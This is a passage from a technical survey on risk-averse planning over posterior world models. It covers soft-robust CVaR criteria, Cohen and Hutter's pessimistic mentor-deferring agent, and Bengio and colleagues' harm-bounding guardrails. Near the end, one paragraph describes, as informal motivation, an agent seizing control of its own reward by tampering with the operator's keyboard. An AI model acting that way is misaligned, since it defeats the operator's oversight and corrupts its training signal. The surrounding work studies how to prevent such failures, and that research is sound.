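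With Gaussian rewards, the percentile problem is already convex for δ below one half, and both criteria subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean return. The CVaR of a Gaussian return at δ = 0.10 lies 1.755 standard deviations below its mean, so the soft-robust planner maximises μ·x − 1.755 λ σ(x). At λ = 0.73 the multiplier is 1.28, the same as in the percentile problem, and both planners choose the same policy. The choice between the criteria therefore matters most when the returns have skewed or irregular distributions, like those of B.

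### Other meanings of "soft-robust"

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, use the same term for an objective without CVaR. In their example, a person chooses between founding a start-up, which may bring a fortune or bankruptcy, and taking a safe teaching job with low pay. A worst-case planner always chooses teaching. The paper instead places a fixed probability distribution on the uncertainty set (the transition models that a worst-case planner guards against) and maximises the average reward over it. A planner who wants more caution can put more probability on the pessimistic models.

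The problem then reduces to ordinary planning with the average transition model. This reduction suits problems where the uncertain model is resampled as the process runs, but if one unknown model holds throughout, the return of the average model can differ from the posterior mean return.

Grand-Clément notes that some researchers also apply the term "soft-robust" to multi-model MDPs, and others to problems in which an adversary may choose any probabilities but is penalized for departing from the expected ones. Here the term always means the weighted sum of mean and CVaR.

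### The criterion as a limited worst case

The soft-robust score is also the result of a worst case over the posterior weights. Imagine an adversary who sees the planner's policy and then changes the weights of the models to make the average return as low as possible. If model i has posterior weight wᵢ, the adversary may give it any weight between

(1 − λ) wᵢ and (1 − λ + λ/δ) wᵢ,

provided that the new weights sum to one. Lobo and colleagues proved that the lowest average the adversary can reach is exactly the soft-robust score.

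With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, each model's weight must be between 0.5 and 5.5 times its posterior weight. Against policy D, the adversary first cuts every weight to its minimum, which frees a total weight of 0.5. Model 5 gives the lowest return, so the adversary raises its weight to the maximum of 0.275. This uses half of the freed weight, and the other half goes to model 4.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
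|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Adversary's weight | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Return of policy D | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The average return under the new weights is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.375 + 0.9 + 0.55 = 4.625, as before.

Grand-Clément gives the general result behind this, that every coherent risk measure is the lowest expected value over some fixed convex set of probability distributions. In a robust MDP, the adversary can choose any transition model in a set, however improbable. The soft-robust adversary can only shift weight between models, and an improbable model can gain only a limited amount. This form also suggests why a planner who doesn't dislike risk might still be cautious. If they distrust the prior, they may want a policy that would still do well if the posterior weights were somewhat wrong.

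### Removing the optimizer's curse

Lobo and colleagues also used the criterion to study the optimizer's curse. They defined the post-decision surprise as the true return of the chosen policy minus the value the planner computed for it. The curse occurs when this surprise is negative on average. They proved that the average surprise is zero for a soft-robust planner with λ = 0 and static uncertainty, and that it is never negative for larger λ.

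Given the data, the true model is distributed according to the posterior. The planner's computed value at λ = 0 is the chosen policy's posterior mean return, so it equals the policy's average true return given those data. The difference between them therefore remains zero when averaged over all possible data sets. For λ above 0, the computed value cannot exceed the policy's posterior mean return, because a CVaR never exceeds the mean.

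Choosing the best option does not bias the posterior mean here. Suppose a clinic tries ten treatments once each, and their unknown success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The clinic adopts one that succeeded. Its observed success rate is 100 per cent, but its posterior mean is two-thirds. Over many such clinics, the adopted treatments succeed two-thirds of the time.

In the test with five states and three actions, planning with raw frequencies produced negative surprise, which planning with the average model reduced only slightly and the static criterion eliminated. Those tests drew the true model from the planner's prior, as the theorem requires. A planner with an overoptimistic prior would still be disappointed. The theorem also assumes the exact posterior, and a planner can overfit by optimising over a small sample of models.

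The percentile criterion offers no such protection. At δ = 0.10 it assigns B a return of 6, but B's posterior mean is 4.7, so a planner who used 6 as a forecast would receive 1.3 less than expected on average.

### An exact method for deterministic policies

Lobo and colleagues compute the best deterministic policy with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It solves one MDP for every sampled model and forces all of them to use the same policy. Let uᵢ(s, a) be the occupancy of state s and action a under model i, multiplied by the model's weight wᵢ, and let rᵢ be the vector of average rewards under that model. The program is to

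maximise (1 − λ) Σᵢ rᵢ·uᵢ + λ ( b − Σᵢ yᵢ / δ )

subject to

- yᵢ ≥ wᵢ b − rᵢ·uᵢ and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every model i,
- the balance equations for uᵢ under model i, with the starting probabilities multiplied by wᵢ,
- uᵢ(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) · wᵢ / (1 − γ),
- π(s, a) equal to 0 or 1, with exactly one action chosen in each state.

The variables b and yᵢ reproduce the CVaR formula, with yᵢ as the weighted shortfall of model i below the threshold b. The third constraint requires every model to use the same policy π. If the policy does not use action a in state s, then π(s, a) = 0 and the occupancy of that state-action pair must be zero under every model. If the policy does use a in s, the constraint has no effect, because the total occupancy of model i is wᵢ / (1 − γ) and no single entry can exceed the total.

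Modern solvers handle small programs of this kind well, but the programs grow quickly. With 51 states, 5 actions and 100 sampled models, the program has 255 binary variables and 25,500 occupancy variables. Lobo and colleagues do not expect the formulation to scale beyond small problems.

Deterministic policies are easier to reproduce and diagnose, and they avoid randomising treatments outside a medical trial, which may be unethical. But restricting the choice to deterministic policies can lower the score substantially. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, where p is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a stationary deterministic policy returns 4.74 under one model and 0 under the other. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, it scores 1.18. Choosing each action half the time at the start gives the same return under both models and scores 2.37, and the policy that learns from the first round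 scores 4.29.

### An approximation that works state by state

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues replace the criterion with a robust MDP in two steps. The exact criterion averages the models' returns using the adversary's weights. The first step instead averages the models themselves, using the same weights, and computes the return of the averaged model. The adversary then in effect chooses a transition model from the set of all permitted averages.

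In a rectangular set, the adversary can pick the worst transition probabilities separately for each state, or for each state and action. The set of permitted averages is not rectangular, since the same weights apply in every state, and robust planning over non-rectangular sets is NP-hard in general. The second step lets the adversary choose different weights in each state. This makes the set larger and the adversary stronger, but it allows the planner to use value iteration. In the simplest version, where the weights may also differ between actions, the planner computes for each action and each sampled model

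qᵢ(a) = Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s, a, s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ).

The planner then takes (1 − λ) times the mean of these values over the models plus λ times their CVaR, and chooses the action with the highest result. If the weights may differ only between states, the best choice may be a random mixture of actions, which the planner can find by solving a small linear program. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) also places a posterior risk measure inside the Bellman equation. For very large or continuous state spaces, Lobo and colleagues' soft-robust value iteration algorithm approximates v by a weighted sum of state features and fits the weights to simulated episodes.

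The second step can only lower the computed value, but the first can make it too high or too low. In the earlier example of a process that gives a reward of 1 per step until it ends, the average model's return was too low. If the reward were −1 per step instead, the average model would give −1.333 and the true mean would be −1.386, so the approximation would be too high. The algorithm's value is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's soft-robust score.

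Lobo and colleagues bound the loss from using the approximate policy by

( 2γ r_max ε₁ + ε₂ ) / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The quantity ε₁ is the largest difference between the occupancies of any one policy under two of the sampled models, added up over the states. It is zero if the models agree on how often each policy visits each state. The quantity ε₂ reflects the adversary's freedom to choose different weights in different states. It vanishes if the models have the same order from best to worst in every state and for every action, because the adversary would then choose the same weights everywhere.

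The bound is informative only when the models are very similar. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. The first term of the bound is 18 ε₁, which exceeds 20 once ε₁ is above 1.1. Since the total occupancy is 10, this happens when two models differ on where a policy spends about 6 per cent of its discounted time. The bound identifies what causes the error, but for most problems only experiments can show how large it is.

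### Pest control and cancer treatment

In the first experiment, a grower chooses among five pesticide actions of increasing strength. The state is the number of pests trapped, from 0 to 50, and the reward is the crop profit minus the pesticide cost. Lobo and colleagues generated 300 transitions from one simulated episode, fitted a population model to them and drew 100 transition models from the posterior. They set λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.30.

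Lobo and colleagues compared the mixed-integer program's policy with two others. A nominal policy, optimal for the average model, had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy, optimized for the worst case in a Bayesian credible region (a set of models that contains the true one with a stated posterior probability), was safer but had a lower mean return and still had a fat tail of bad results. When they varied λ, both the exact mixed-integer program and soft-robust value iteration achieved better combinations of mean and CVaR than two robust methods aimed at the percentile criterion.

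This result favours the soft-robust methods to some extent by design, because they optimise mean and CVaR. The experiment also used 100 models sampled from the posterior both to compute the policies and to evaluate them. The simulated pests followed logistic growth, which slows as the population rises, but the fitted model assumed exponential growth. The results therefore do not show how the policies would have performed on the simulated farm.

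The cancer experiment used separate models for training and testing. A simulator describes a tumour by four numbers, and the planner decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. Lobo and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression to 600 transitions from 20 simulated patients. They compared soft-robust value iteration, at λ = 0.25, 0.75 and 1, with two versions of soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses neural networks. One version averaged over the models, as Derman and colleagues do, and the other planned for the worst of them. They trained five agents with each method and measured the CVaR at δ = 0.10.

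With a suitable λ, soft-robust value iteration had both a higher mean and a higher CVaR than either alternative. Some of this advantage may come from the learning algorithm, since soft-robust value iteration used a linear value function and the alternatives used neural networks. On the training models, a larger λ improved the CVaR and a smaller λ improved the mean, as intended. This pattern did not fully hold on the test models, and one likely reason is the small training sample. The paper's main text gives 100 training models and the appendix gives 50, so the worst tenth contained only ten or five models.

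Results were more modest in two further tests, on managing a shop's inventory and on swimming against a river's current. Soft-robust value iteration did much better than planning with credible regions. It had a similar mean return to a percentile method that used smaller sets, but a better CVaR. In the river problem, the best CVaR came at λ = 0.75, even though λ = 1 puts all the weight on CVaR. An exact optimiser evaluated on its own sample would do at least as well at λ = 1, so the result reflects the approximation, the sampling or both.

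### Later work on risk over a posterior

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) improves the policy directly, which avoids the robust approximation. The method accepts any coherent risk measure over the posterior and any loss that is convex in the occupancy measure. For example, the loss can measure how far a policy's visits to the states differ from those of an expert it should imitate. Losses of this kind generally have no Bellman equation.

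The method uses the reweighting form. It draws models from the posterior, computes the current policy's loss under each, and finds the adversary's weights. It then adjusts the policy in the direction that most reduces the reweighted average loss, and repeats. For CVaR, the weights are 1/δ for models in the worst fraction δ and zero for the rest. The soft-robust criterion is also coherent, so the same method would apply. At λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, the weights would be 5.5 for the worst tenth of models and 0.5 for the rest.

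Wang and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/√r, where T is the number of steps and r the number of models drawn per step. Halving the error takes about sixteen times as many draws in total. For a fixed posterior, the method may also stop at a policy that no small change can improve, even though a better policy exists. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true model and the optimal risk-averse policy approaches the optimal policy for that model.

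The method was tested on Frozen Lake, a standard grid-world problem, with 50 independent data sets of each size. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) under the true model.

| Method | 5 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (δ = 1) | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.5 | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.1 | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Most likely model only | 37.06 | 33.34 |
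| Worst case near the most likely model, best setting | 35.22 | 32.86 |
| Optimal policy for the true model | 32.50 | 32.50 |

With five observations, the most cautious version's loss was both the lowest on average and the least variable. With 50 observations, the differences between the three Bayesian versions nearly disappeared. Caution need not reduce average performance when data are scarce, because a policy that depends on a few observations can also do badly on average. However, these results come from one small problem, and a planner with the right prior and an exact optimiser could not improve the average by adding caution.

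These methods measure risk across models. *RASR* (2022) extends the soft-robust approach to randomness within each model, using entropic risk measures instead of CVaR. With the basic entropic measure, the adversary may choose any weights on the possible outcomes but incurs a penalty that grows with the weights' distance from the original probabilities.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, also address both kinds of uncertainty, but without a prior. They use CVaR for chance and a credal set for epistemic uncertainty. A credal set contains every probability distribution that is plausible given the data. In their construction, a distribution is plausible if its likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the highest likelihood that any distribution achieves. The decision rule then selects the prediction or action p that minimises

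max over q in the credal set of E_q( max( ℓ(p, Y) − v, 0 ) ),

where Y is the outcome, ℓ is the loss and v is the threshold above which losses count as bad.

Löhr and colleagues argue that CVaR alone is unsafe because it can only reweight outcomes whose estimated probability is above zero. Suppose a car has crossed a dangerous stretch of road five times without a crash. The raw estimate of the crash probability is zero, and it stays zero when CVaR multiplies it by 1/δ. A credal set with a cut-off of 15 per cent contains every crash probability p for which (1 − p)⁵ ≥ 0.15, so it includes values up to about 0.32.

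In their driving experiment, a short route through three hazardous cells is better on average than a long detour but ends in a crash about 27 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised the estimated average reward always took the short route. An agent that applied CVaR to the raw estimates also took it when the data contained too few observations of the hazard. The agent with credal sets never crashed, however few observations it had. In a separate test on increasingly corrupted medical images, the credal method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on CVaR and lost little average accuracy in its predicted probabilities.

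The driving experiment shows the danger of ignoring epistemic uncertainty, but it does not compare credal sets with a posterior. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian planner who had seen five safe crossings would estimate the crash probability at one in seven, and so would also have a reason to avoid the hazard. The credal approach is most useful to a planner who cannot defend any particular prior, though that planner must still choose the cut-off. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can come with formal guarantees.

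### Choosing λ and δ

Lobo and colleagues describe λ and δ as domain-specific and give no rule for setting them. In the five-model example with δ = 0.10, the planner chooses A when λ is below 0.14, D when it is between 0.14 and 0.68, and C when it is higher. No value of λ leads to B. Moving from D to C lowers the mean return by 2.1 and raises the CVaR by 1.0, so the planner has to decide whether the improvement in the worst tenth of the posterior justifies the lower mean.

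The choice of λ depends on how large a loss the planner can absorb. A company with hundreds of separate sites, whose unknown models are independent, will earn close to the average in total and has little reason to set λ far above zero. At zero, the planner maximises the posterior expected return, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes as neutral towards ambiguity. A hospital choosing one treatment protocol, or a farmer who would go bankrupt after one bad season, has only one draw from the posterior and may reasonably choose a much higher λ.

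The choice of δ matters less in this example. With λ = 0.5, D has the best score at δ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. In a larger problem, a small δ makes the score depend on very few sampled models.

The score is also harder to explain than a percentile, because D's 4.625 is neither its average return nor a level that it reaches with a stated probability. A planner who reports to others can give the score's two parts separately, as a mean of 6.75 and a CVaR of 2.5. Since CVaR never exceeds VaR, D returns at least 2.5 with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

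Some planners may find it easier to set a minimum CVaR and maximise the mean subject to it. This approach can select deterministic policies that no λ would. Suppose a fifth policy had a mean of 5.5 and a CVaR of 3.0. Either C or D would score higher at every λ, but a planner who required a CVaR of at least 3 would choose the fifth policy from the five.

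## Planning for the worst of the most probable world models

The percentile and soft-robust criteria guard against low returns, so they protect a planner only from outcomes to which its models assign low rewards. A complex environment also has failures that nobody thought to describe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid such failures. Limiting the agent to actions that a trusted person has already taken in the same state would not be enough, because the same state hardly ever recurs and, if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe before may not be safe now. Cohen and Hutter argue that robust MDPs do not help either, because the planner must already know the transition probabilities approximately everywhere. Learning them requires exploration, including visits to the failures that the planner should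 avoid.

Their agent therefore reasons about world models, which are more general than transition models. A world model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history of actions, observations and rewards, so it needs no Markov assumption. The agent has a prior over a countable class of world models, which may be as large as the set of all world models whose probabilities a computer program can approximate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter multiply the return by 1 − γ so that it also lies between 0 and 1, and call the result the policy's value.

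### The most-probable set

The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1, which sets how pessimistic the agent is. At every time step, the agent

1. updates the posterior weights of the world models by Bayes' rule,
2. ranks the models from most to least probable,
3. takes models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds β, and
4. finds the policy whose lowest value over these models is highest, and takes that policy's first action.

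If Mₜ is the set from step 3 and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π under model ν from the current history onwards, the policy in step 4 is the one that attains

max over π of ( min over ν in Mₜ of V(π, ν) ).

The five-model example has negative returns, which Cohen and Hutter's agent never faces, but the rule works the same way. The table gives each policy's lowest return over the set.

| β | Models in the set | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | Choice |
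|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1–2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 8 | A |
| 0.80 | 1–3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 0.90 | 1–4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 0.95 | 1–5 | 1 | −20 | 3 | 2 | C |

At β = 0.90, the first three models have a total weight of 0.85, so the set also includes the fourth, which brings the total to 0.95. The agent chooses B, as the percentile criterion does at δ = 0.10, although the two rules do not always agree. At β = 0.95, the first four models are not enough because their total must exceed β, so the set also includes the fifth, which rules out B. Once a model is in the set, its weight no longer matters, so model 4 counts as much as model 1, which is four times as probable.

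Without the cut-off, the worst case would be as useless as it is over a whole Dirichlet posterior, because for any action the class of all computable world models includes one in which that action leads to ruin. Cohen and Hutter adapted the rule from an agent by Sunehag and Hutter that encourages exploration by planning for the best model in a finite set. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents eventually behave optimally in finite and compact classes of environments. Cohen and Hutter separately showed that this kind of optimality is incompatible with safe behaviour.

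### Changing plans

The agent follows its plan for one step, then builds a new set and plans again, and the new plan may contradict the old one. Suppose that at β = 0.90 the agent has started on policy B, then makes an observation that is three times as probable under model 5 as under each of the others. Model 5's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.136, and model 4's falls from 0.10 to 0.091. The weights of models 1, 2, 3 and 5 now total 0.909, so model 5 replaces model 4 in the set. If the returns from here on are still those of the example, B's minimum drops from 6 to −20 and the agent switches to C.

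The earlier minimum of 6 was the worst result of following B to the end, over the four models then in the set, so it did not guarantee what the agent would earn. A plan may include reactions to future observations, but the agent evaluates those reactions with its current set and ignores that it will later use a different one.

The definition requires a single model to hold for the whole plan, but the algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix works backwards from a finite horizon and takes the minimum over the models at every step, so the worst model may change between steps. This can make the computed value much lower. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 on odd steps and 0.1 on even steps under one model, and the reverse under another. With γ = 0.9, taking it at every step has a value of at least 0.48 under either model, but the algorithm would compute about 0.10. The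 theorems below apply to the definition.

### When to ask a mentor

A pessimistic agent acting on its own may never learn which model is correct. Suppose it knows that one action gives a reward of 0.3 at every step. A second action gives 0.9 under a model with weight 0.9, and nothing under a model with weight 0.1. At β = 0.95 both models are in the set. If the agent plans to try the second action once and return to the first if it gets no reward, the plan's minimum value is 0.27 when γ = 0.9, which is less than the 0.3 from always taking the first action. The agent therefore keeps taking the first action and never collects the evidence that could change its choice.

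Forcing the agent to explore is not a solution when mistakes may be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one.

Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that the designers already trust. At any step the agent can defer, which means that the mentor chooses the action. The agent has a second posterior, over models of the mentor's policy, which it updates only after steps on which it deferred. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and computes X, the value of the sampled mentor policy in the sampled world. It compares X with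 Y, the highest minimum value that any plan of its own achieves, and defers if

X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever Y = 0, since every plan then has a value of zero under some model in the set.

In the example above, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the second action. It samples the favourable model with probability 0.9, which gives X = 0.9 and Y = 0.3, and Z is below X − Y = 0.6 with probability 0.3. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.27 at each step. If the favourable model is true, the first reward of 0.9 rules out the other model. The agent then takes the second action itself and stops deferring because X no longer exceeds Y.

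The noise Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent sometimes defers even when the mentor's advantage is slight. Z can also exceed 1, the largest possible difference between two values, so the agent always has some chance of acting for itself unless Y is zero.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight. They also assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive level, although the agent may believe that zero reward is possible.

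Under these assumptions, the largest error that any model in the set of most probable models makes about the probability of any future event shrinks to zero with probability one. The proof relies on every model in the class either converging to the true model's predictions or losing all its weight. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the limits of the weights sum to one, so no weight is lost to ever less probable models. The set therefore eventually contains only models from a finite group of survivors, all of which converge to the true predictions. This convergence covers only what happens under the agent's actual behaviour, including its deferrals, so the models can disagree indefinitely about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes.

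In the long run, the value of the agent's policy is also at least as high as the mentor's. Suppose the mentor's value exceeded the agent's by some fixed margin again and again. The true world model and the true mentor model each keep some posterior weight, so the agent would sometimes sample both, find the advantage and defer. It would defer often enough to learn where the mentor's next k actions lead, and the models in the set would agree about those k steps. If the extra reward came within those steps, the agent would already plan to collect it, because it chooses the plan with the highest minimum value. The mentor's advantage must therefore lie more than k steps ahead. This is true for every k, but discounting limits the value of rewards that far ahead to γᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so no fixed margin can persist.

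The probability of deferring then tends to zero. The agent defers only when Z is smaller than the mentor's apparent advantage, and that advantage tends to zero or becomes negative for every pair of models that keeps its weight. Y = 0 also stops occurring, because the minimum value of the agent's policy approaches the policy's true value, which is positive.

The agent can do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of ½, so its value is 0.75. An agent that alternated, starting with tails, would have a value of only 0.74 at γ = 0.9, because each larger reward comes a step after a smaller one and is discounted more. To match the mentor from every point onwards, the agent must choose heads more than half the time. This is true for every β, so raising β does not make the agent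 merely imitate the mentor.

These results hold in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent that has entered "Hell" counts as a success by this standard, since nobody could do better from there. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. In their setting, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

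That stronger result assumes instead that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and transfer what it has learned between similar ones. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the space of situations. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. Some such assumption is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world model has positive weight in a countable class.

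### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that, for any event E that has never happened before, if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that first causes E, or E never happens.

The proof pairs the true world model with a doomed model that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before E, their predictions match, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The doomed model must be in the set whenever its weight is above 1 − β, because the models outside the set have a total weight below that. In that case, any plan that would cause E now has a minimum value of zero. If some other plan has a positive minimum, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the agent defers.

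The remaining danger is that misleading data reduce the weights of both models. Cohen and Hutter show that the reciprocal of the true model's weight is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Someone who bought such a quantity as if it were a share could not expect a profit. If it had more than a 1 in c chance of ever growing c-fold, buying it and selling at that point would be profitable on average. The true model's weight therefore falls to 1/c of its prior value with probability at most 1/c. Writing w_E for the prior weight of the doomed model, the result is

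Pr( the agent never causes E for the first time ) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w_E.

If w_E is one in a million, a failure probability of at most 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999999. The designers need not describe E to the agent, but they need some idea of w_E to know whether their β is high enough. One β covers many events at once, because failure can occur only if the true model's weight falls, which does not depend on the event. Letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent starts can help, since the true model and the doomed one will probably both gain weight.

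The doomed model can have weight only if it is in the class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can detect within corresponding limits. An event here is a set of histories that end with an action, so it can be the action that makes a disaster inevitable, even if nobody could recognise that at the time.

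The theorem applies equally to good and bad unprecedented events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave both to the mentor. According to a discussion post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an agent with a safe β might never become much more capable than a human. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful in their appendix, though neither view has been proved. They expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit any pattern that is 99 per cent likely to be real, and they think people very often miss such patterns.

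Cohen and Hutter also discuss, only as informal motivation, an agent that might seize control of its own reward, for instance by taking over the keyboard on which an operator types it. In one world model, reward is whatever number the keyboard transmits, and in another it is the operator's satisfaction. An agent that averaged over the two might tamper with the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from tampering, because the operator would not be satisfied.

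Pessimism can also apply to imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.3. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends such an imitator as the baseline for a reinforcement learner that must stay close to trusted behaviour. With an ordinary Bayesian imitator as the baseline, the learner can exploit strange actions that the imitator is not confident enough to exclude.

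### If the true model is missing or the class is too large

All of these guarantees depend on the true model being in the class. If it isn't, the posterior may never settle. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin and a planner who considers only two biased ones, which land heads with probability p and 1 − p. The ratio of their weights depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the planner never stops alternating between near certainty of one bias and near certainty of the other. With p = 0.6, ten more heads than tails gives one model a weight of 0.98, and a difference of that size is common after 100 flips. At β = 0.95, the most-probable set would then contain a single wrong model, and the pessimist would plan only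 for that model.

A larger class of models makes the assumption safer but the agent harder to compute. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple. Planning takes a lot of computation even with few models. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerated error of 0.1, their algorithm looks 22 steps ahead. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, it must evaluate 8²², or about 7 × 10¹⁹, possible futures for each decision.

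A practical version would need approximations. In the forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an adversary learns a world model from the agent's data, and this model must fit the data almost as well as the best available one. This constraint replaces the ranking by posterior weight, which avoids computing a posterior. But the precedent theorem relies on the doomed model being in the set at every step, and a learned adversary might not find it.

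### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use cautious but plausible models for a narrower task. Their guardrail rejects an action proposed by another system if the probability of harm might be too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One theory is correct, but if nobody knows which, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper limit. Some theories are much less credible than others, though, so the guardrail has to weigh each prediction against the plausibility of the theory behind it.

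Suppose the five models of the running example are now theories about a proposed action, with the following predictions.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 4 | Theory 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of harm | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Weight × harm | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Weight ÷ running total | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.105 | 0.05 |

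One method picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the limit. Here it picks theory 5, which gives a limit of 0.90. Theory 5 has one eighth the weight of theory 1 but predicts a probability of harm ninety times as high. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues proved that this limit is eventually at least the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory has no more weight than the true theory but at least as large a product, so it must predict at least as high a probability of harm. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

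An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the same martingale argument as Cohen and Hutter. Let η be the allowed probability that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − η, the true theory's weight never falls below η times its prior weight, so the true probability of harm is at most the largest product in the table divided by η times that prior weight. This limit is often useless because it can exceed 1. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.2 and η is 0.1, the table's largest product, 0.045, gives a limit of 0.045 / 0.02 = 2.25.

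A tighter version of the guardrail resembles the most-probable set. It goes down the ranking, keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total, and takes the highest probability of harm among them. With α = 0.10 it keeps the first four theories and the limit is 0.30. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the fifth theory and raises the limit to 0.90. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − η if α is smaller than η times the true theory's prior weight, because the true theory then always stays in the set. The designer does not know that prior weight, and so must guess how small to make α.

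Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions with uncertain rewards, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. A large α allowed many fatal actions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with η = 0.1 would require α below about 0.0001. The theorem gives no guarantee for any α above 1/1,024, and at large α the guardrail usually underestimated the probability of harm for actions where it was really one half.

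More data may not eliminate excessive caution, because some simple theories could fit any amount of evidence and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Another open problem is how to find the cautious theories quickly enough to check each action.

Later proposals for such guardrails rely more on the posterior as a whole. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that one AI system estimate the probability that another's output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety policy. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues train a predictor to approximate the posterior, and withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. In the five-theory example,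 the posterior average is 0.10, well below the cautious limits of 0.30 and 0.90. With averaging, an improbable theory that predicts disaster counts only in proportion to its weight, so the guardrail is less likely to block harmless actions. It also depends more on the posterior giving real dangers enough weight, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether a posterior based on finite data will do so.

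## How a worst case over probable models compares with a quantile

In the five-model example, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent at β = 0.90 and a percentile planner at δ = 0.10 both choose policy B. Both set aside some models of small total weight and judge each policy by its lowest return under the rest. They can still choose different policies in other cases, because they select the models to set aside differently.

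### The quantile as the best available worst case

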